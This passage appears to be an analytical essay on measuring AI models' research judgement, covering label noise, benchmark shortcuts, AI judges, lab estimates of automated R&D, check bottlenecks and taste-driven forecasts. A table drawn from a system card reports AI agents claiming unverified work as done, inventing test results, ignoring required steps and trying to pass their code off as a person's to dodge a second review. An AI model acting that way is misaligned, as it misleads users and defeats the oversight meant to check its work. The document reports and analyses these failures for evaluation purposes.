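If the labels contain mistakes, even a perfect judge will lose points. The agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose two raters are equally good, each is right with probability q, and they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = agreement.

Other researchers agreed with TASTE's labels 77% of the time, which implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time (q = 0.87). A perfect judge would then score about 87% against one researcher's labels. A judge that is right with probability a would score aq + (1 − a)(1 − q), so Fable's score of 60% would mean it is right about 64% of the time. The gap between model and researcher is therefore 64% against 87%, which is wider than the 60% against 77% in the raw scores.

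These assumptions are doubtful, and TASTE's labels could be more or less accurate than they imply. The labels come from researchers who were confident after a discussion, so they are probably more accurate than the scores that Baig and colleagues checked them against. If those scores were right 80% of the time, the labels would have to be right 95% of the time to produce the same 77% agreement. But if researchers share a prejudice, they will agree without being right, and the labels will be less accurate than they look. The 77% is also an estimate that combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

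Label noise also makes a test less sensitive. If the labels are 87% accurate, a judge that is truly right 60% of the time would score 57%, and distinguishing that score from chance would take about 360 pairs instead of 194.

### Closing off shortcuts

A model can also score well without judging anything. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways to do this in the pilot of its own test, which asked models to pick the better of two designs. Always choosing the first design would have scored 95.6%, because the better one usually came first. A rule that looked only for certain words in the file names scored 91.2%. Both faults are easy to fix by randomising the order and renaming the files. Evaluators can find such faults by scoring simple rules that ignore the content.

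Matched versions remove many subtler cues, such as topic and writing quality, because the sound package and the flawed one differ only in the flaw. A judge should normally see only one version per session, as in real research. If the test shows both together, it should show them in both orders and credit only consistent answers.

A test that contains only flawed work rewards a judge for rejecting everything, so it needs sound controls too. False objections to these controls can fall in number while rising as a share of all objections. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a more detailed prompt, its false objections to 15 clean machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. An author would have fewer false objections to answer, but an editor would have slightly less reason to trust each objection. Evaluators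 should report both figures alongside the share of flaws found, and check whether a change of prompt made the model better at telling flawed work from sound work or only changed how readily it objects.

To test judgement separately from coding, evaluators need to use the same coder for every model. The choice of coder still matters. Kanke's auditors judged 18% of the experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 carried out unsound, compared with 3% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol carried out. Kanke had both coders run experiments for all six models, so that no model would look like a poor designer because it was paired with the worse coder.

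Stated probabilities let evaluators test whether a judge is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the checkers' confidence was too poorly calibrated to decide which papers could skip human review. Users need to know how far they can rely on a checker's confidence, even if the checker finds nearly every error.

Finally, evaluators should give people and models the same items, time, tools and opportunity for discussion. If experts assess only part of the material, as in the Center for Open Science's plan, the comparison should use only that part.

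### AI judges scoring AI work

Expert time is scarce, so evaluators often use AI models to score the answers. AI judges agree with one another far more than people do. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), three AI judges chose the better hypothesis in each of 100 pairs and reached a kappa of 0.97, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People who compared 100 pairs of computer-science hypotheses reached 0.44. But the AI judge matched the human majority on only 77% of those pairs, and on 96% of the pairs with a large difference in quality.

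A majority vote of three judges that nearly always agree is little more accurate than a single judge. If each judge matched the human majority on 77% of pairs and their errors were independent, any two judges would agree on only 65% of pairs, and the vote would match the human majority on 87%. If the judges almost always agreed, the vote would stay close to 77%. Near-perfect agreement can therefore be a sign that the judges make the same mistakes.

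Comparing an AI judge's scores with experts' average scores can make the judge look better than it is, because averaging raises the correlation, as it did for GPT-5 Pro's reviews. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 research proposals had a correlation of 0.56, and the three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. A third expert of the same quality would have a correlation of 0.56/√((1 + 0.56)/2), or 0.63, with that average, so the AI judges probably did slightly worse than another expert would.

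*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. A judge can reach this level of agreement by finding the view that most experts share, whether or not that view is correct. The comparison also covers only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the judge's agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%.

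The circularity is worse when the judge is related to the model it scores. *IdeaScientist* found that a Claude judge was more biased towards its own model family than a Qwen judge was. In Kanke's study, agents' rankings of experiments agreed more with judges from the same company than with other judges. Using another company's model as the judge reduces this bias, but it doesn't help with mistakes that all models tend to make.

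AI judges are more reliable when a person has already decided what the right answer is. The scientists who supplied the problems for *Into the Unknown* wrote their conditions before they saw any AI-generated paper. The AI judge agreed with them on all 41 judgements about whether a paper had followed the intended direction. Agreement fell to about 69% on quality and impact, and *Into the Unknown* leaves those questions to experts. In a test of judgement about results, a model can reasonably check whether a review mentions a planted flaw, but it should not decide which results are flawed.

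### When a test becomes a training target

If developers train on a good test, a higher score no longer shows better judgement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), for example, draws research goals and grading rubrics from papers and uses them for both training and evaluation. Such training may teach a real skill, but it may also teach the habits of whoever supplied the labels. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often justified their choices by noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Because a single researcher supplied a large share of TASTE's labels, a model could raise its score by learning that person's preferences without getting better at judging proposals. Baig and colleagues share the benchmark only on request.

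Authors adapt to automated reviewers too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* calls for a halt to AI-generated reviews until they meet certain requirements, including resistance to gaming. Hullman answers that no reviewer that relies on measurable signals can resist gaming, because authors will shift their effort to whatever the reviewer rewards and away from things that are harder to measure, such as better theory.

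That argument is persuasive for any fixed set of criteria, but evaluators can make gaming harder by keeping the test items secret and replacing them often. They can also keep one kind of flaw out of all training material. If a trained model gets better at spotting the familiar flaws but not that one, it has mostly learned what the test looks for, not how to judge results in general.

### A test with a budget for checks

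Kanke proposes giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, and giving human researchers the same budget. A similar design could test judgement about results. An agent would receive packages of results, some robust and some spurious, use its budget to run further checks on the ones it doubted, and state how likely each result was to hold.

Evaluators would start with 100 unpublished experiments in a field where experiments are cheap to run, such as machine learning. Each would yield two packages on the same topic, with similar write-ups and p-values. The method works in the robust package but has no effect in the spurious one, where the apparent gain comes from leaked test data, an unfair comparison, a miscopied number or reporting only the best of 20 runs. A result "holds" if a large new run, with clean data and corrected code, gives an effect in the claimed direction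 and at least half the claimed size. Evaluators would complete these runs before the test.

The agent would see 20 write-ups at a time, never including both twins from a pair, and have 60 credits to spend. On average, half the results would be robust, but the share would vary between batches without warning so that the agent couldn't rely on a fixed base rate.

| Check | Credits | What it can expose |
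|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code on the same data | 1 | Numbers that don't match the output |
| Read the code and full logs | 3 | Leaks, unfair comparisons and unreported runs |
| Try other defensible analyses | 3 | A result that depends on one choice |
| Rerun the same code on new data | 8 | Luck and selective reporting, but not a leak built into the code |

All four checks on all 20 packages would cost 300 credits, so the agent could afford a fifth of them. Evaluators would run every check in advance, so the agent would write no code and everyone who bought a given check would get the same output.

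The agent would state a probability for each result before buying anything and again at the end. The main score would be the Brier score of the final probabilities, which rewards spending on results the agent is unsure about. Suppose a rerun on new data succeeds for 80% of robust results and 5% of spurious ones. If the agent starts at 50%, a success should raise its probability to 94% and a failure should lower it to 17%, which cuts the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.11. If it starts at a well-calibrated 95%, the same eight-credit check cuts the expected score only from 0.048 to 0.040, about a twentieth as much.

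The score can be broken down further:

- The first set of probabilities measures how well the agent judges a write-up alone.
- A second run, in which the agent receives randomly chosen checks of the same total cost, shows whether its own choice of checks helped.
- The difference between the probabilities for two twins shows whether the agent responded to the flaw or to the writing.
- The shares of spurious results rated above 50% and robust results rated below 50% give both kinds of error, and evaluators can list the misses by type of flaw.

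Evaluators would also score a simple formula that uses only the p-value and sample size, because an agent that can't beat it has added nothing by reading the write-ups. Researchers in the field would take the test too, with the same write-ups, credits and time limit. A model can take every batch in a fresh session, but a person who saw both twins would remember the first, so evaluators would split the researchers into two groups and show each group one package from every pair. After each round, evaluators would publish the used packages and build new ones, with at least one kind of flaw that no earlier round contained.

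## What do these results mean for claims of automated research?

AI companies now publish estimates of how much of their own research AI does. Most measure how much work agents finish or how little help they need, but an agent can finish a task without help and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents at the company complete research tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to better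 models alone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report that preceded another of the same name, described how the company judged success. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company has since updated this method. Classifying tasks this way works well for fixing a crash, because the program either runs or doesn't. But suppose a researcher asks whether a change to the training data helped, and the agent doing the task says yes because of one lucky run. If the researcher accepts the answer, nothing in the record shows that it is wrong. The classifier would probably count the task as a success or set it aside as uncertain, and neither would lower the success rate.

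Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking a different quantity, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks, and separate Claude graders rated AI's role on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of the work from a general prompt and people only supervise. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

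The scale shows who did the work, so research counts the same whether Claude's conclusion was right or wrong. If researchers stopped checking agents' answers, both companies' figures could rise, because OpenAI would record fewer interventions and more of Anthropic's work would fit the description of level 4. There is no evidence that this has happened. According to OpenAI's September report, people still judged which ideas and results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote.

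METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether AI is speeding up progress itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. The main evidence METR could publish is an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

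Measuring progress would reveal many wrong conclusions, because a training method that only seemed to work won't improve the next model. METR's estimate is therefore the best evidence that agents speed up research despite their weaknesses in judgement. But it covers progress on well-specified tasks, where success is easiest to recognise. Outsiders also can't check most of it, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

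Asking researchers is a poor substitute. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. That suggests the agents are very useful, but it doesn't show how much they speed up research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the survey's sample size and framing, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

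### Engineering and research judgement

Anthropic publishes a system card for each model it releases, reporting its tests and its assessment of the risks. In June, it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The card reports that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines engineering as writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training.

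To show where the model fell short of competent researchers, Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday sessions for clear mistakes and group them by type. The card describes five of these groups, with an example of each.

| Mistake | Sessions, out of 886 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an unverified guess as fact | 41 | Called a software release healthy after checking for only one kind of error |
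| Reporting work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | Called a workflow "verified end-to-end" without running it |
| Working around a block | 9 | Tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review |
| Ignoring an instruction or required step | 4 | Used a tool that could have disrupted the user's video meeting |
| Inventing details | 3 | Reported a security problem from a test it never ran |

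Anthropic deliberately chose engineering examples, but the two most common mistakes are failures to check a result. In three of the five examples, the mistake became apparent only when the user questioned a claim or ran the code. Claude could find only mistakes that left a trace in the session, so the true rates are probably higher.

METR tested the model before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded, with limited confidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

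The card also contains some evidence of better judgement. In one biology task, models had to predict which variants of a virus's shell would package DNA, and could use a potentially misleading dataset. Earlier models did worse when they had the dataset, but Mythos 5 did not. However, reviewers of its longer biological plans found that it rarely challenged the user's framing and that it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Huang and colleagues had found a similar gap between recognising a flaw and acting on it.

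AI's contribution has grown since June, when Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. None of these assessments shows whether AI has taken over more of the judgement or only does the engineering faster.

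People can also find such data hard to interpret, as with the benchmark index. In June, Anthropic interpreted the index as showing one jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are still consistent with that interpretation, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out.

Evaluators can learn more about judgement by grading agents' work as they would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, including planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, the institute tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

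### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Suppose checking takes 20% of the time on a project, and agents do the other 80% ten times faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s] = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6.

Checking now takes 71% of the remaining time, and the project can never be more than five times faster, however fast the agents become at everything else. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The table shows how the results change with different numbers.

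| Everything except checking | Checking | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 3.6 times faster |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 4.8 times faster |
| 10 times faster | Twice as fast | 5.6 times faster |
| 10 times faster | Takes twice as long | 2.1 times faster |
| 10 times faster | Skipped | 12.5 times faster |

Once the agents are ten times faster, doubling the speed of checking helps more than making everything else another ten times faster. The last row shows why a laboratory might be tempted to stop checking, since it would then appear to speed up the most, at least until it built on a spurious result.

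Checking might become faster or slower. AI reviewers can already find many errors, and rerunning an agent's code takes little human effort. But agents produce more results to check, and their mistakes can be harder to spot in a well-written report. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. For the other two-thirds, the answers may have needed no correction, or the scientists may have checked them elsewhere or not at all.

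Liao and colleagues point out that speeding up some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks stay slow. For example, if agents suggest hypotheses faster than a laboratory can test them, its backlog of untested ideas will grow.

A backlog can also grow while science speeds up. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a year and test them all, and now thinks of 30 and tests 15. Its backlog grows by 15 a year even though it tests 50% more than before. The extra hypotheses help mainly if the laboratory can pick out the best ones to test. Agents may not be much help with that choice yet, since in Kanke's study their rankings of their own experiments were little better than the order in which they had written them.

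A small difference in the size of the bottleneck can greatly change how much faster staff must work to double AI progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times what it observed, which the author takes to mean around 40-fold. Under the formula above, progress doubles at five times the speed if 63% of the work gets faster, and at 40 times the speed if 51% does. If the share were 50% or less, no increase in staff speed would be enough. Nobody has measured the share precisely enough to settle the disagreement.

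### A forecast built on taste

If better research taste lets a laboratory learn more from the same computers, it could also speed up the development of models with even better taste. In a taste-only singularity, this feedback loop would make each advance come faster than the last without any growth in computing power.

The loop in which AI research improves AI will accelerate only if research taste improves faster than the research gets harder. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas run out. If taste also doubles each time, each doubling takes 1.5/2, or 0.75, times as long as the last. Starting from 12 months, the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and even an infinite series of them would fit into 48 months, though physical limits would end the process at some point.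 If taste improves only 1.2-fold each time, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal results into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. Its probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive substitution, made to illustrate what their results would imply if TasteVal measures the kind of taste that frontier AI research needs and the best models' compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months. The new figures also depend on the rest of the AI Futures Model.

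The trend is a weak basis for extrapolating several years ahead. It rests on about a year of data from eight tasks, and its 95% interval runs from a 5-fold to a 130-fold increase per year. At the central estimate of 16-fold, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 would become about 37 within a year. Taken literally, that multiplier means a model would match an expert's 40 hours of computing in 65 minutes, less time than Opus 5.5's average experiment took. Jaffe and Sherburn's comparisons with newer models allow the multiplier to keep rising beyond that point, but it would then be a poor measure of how models compare with people. Final scores on TasteVal show no acceleration.

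It is harder to say whether TasteVal measures the right kind of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that they designed the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback, so the results may overstate progress on research taste in general. They also note that the results may understate it, because Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts and might have done much better with an equal budget.

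Poor judgement about results would not necessarily stop the loop. If a constant share of the agents' findings were spurious, every doubling would take longer by the same factor, but each would still be faster than the last. A growing share of spurious findings could prevent this acceleration, and so could checks that nobody can speed up. If every doubling in the example also needed three months of human checking, the intervals would shrink towards three months but never below it. Such a delay can rule out a singularity and still allow very fast progress, in this case nearly four doublings a year.

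### Mathematics and AI safety research

The best models now beat experts on TasteVal, but on TASTE newer models predict researchers' preferences little better than older ones. This contrast suggests that AI is improving faster on tasks whose results evaluators can verify than on open-ended ones. But noisy labels may explain part of the gap, because they can hide progress on open-ended tasks. Models' judgement improved quickly when evaluators had planted the flaw and so knew the answer, as in Tampered ML. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they test are also getting harder to measure, even though evaluators can score the tasks.

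Mathematics is the clearest case of verifiable work. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If an AI system produces 1,000 attempts at a proof and only one is right, the checker rejects the other 999. A reviewer who passed 5% of the wrong proofs would let through about 50 of them along with the right one. With a checker, an AI system can be a poor judge of its own work and still succeed, because it can keep trying until a proof passes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the theorem is worth proving.

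AI safety research rarely has anything like a proof checker. Researchers can check some findings directly, such as an attack that makes a model ignore its safeguards, by running the attack themselves. It is much harder to check a claim that something is absent, such as that a model has no hidden goals or would never sabotage its developer's work. Such a claim rests on tests that found nothing, so an agent that trusted weak tests as readily as the agents in the shadow evaluations did could report that a dangerous model was safe.

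Wrong conclusions also tend to last longer in safety research. If a laboratory adopts a training method that doesn't work, the next model's scores will probably be disappointing, and somebody will look for the cause. But a safety measure that doesn't work may seem fine until it fails in use. By then, the laboratory may have relied on it when deciding to release a model or give it more freedom.

Plausible errors can survive in published safety tests even when people are in charge. In one of Anthropic's tests for automated research, a model has to make the training code for a small language model run as fast as it can. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had affected every earlier run: the test had not always used the same type of processor. When Anthropic repeated the test with the hardware held constant, Claude Opus 4.7's average speed-up rose from 35-fold to 51-fold. Claude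 Opus 4's rose from 3.0-fold to 3.95-fold, just below the 4-fold mark that Anthropic treats as equivalent to several hours of skilled human work.

The correction did not move any of the ten models that Anthropic re-ran across that mark, and by June the company no longer relied on the test to decide whether a model was dangerous. But the old scores had looked reasonable in successive system cards, and a slightly larger error could have put a model on the wrong side of a threshold while the company still relied on the test.

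OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Agents could contribute where researchers can define and measure success, as Wen and colleagues' agents did when they found better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. It is less clear how they would help with questions that have no such measure. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's contributions to safety and alignment, counted in weeks of work, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Because that figure measures effort, it would be the same even if some of the conclusions were wrong.
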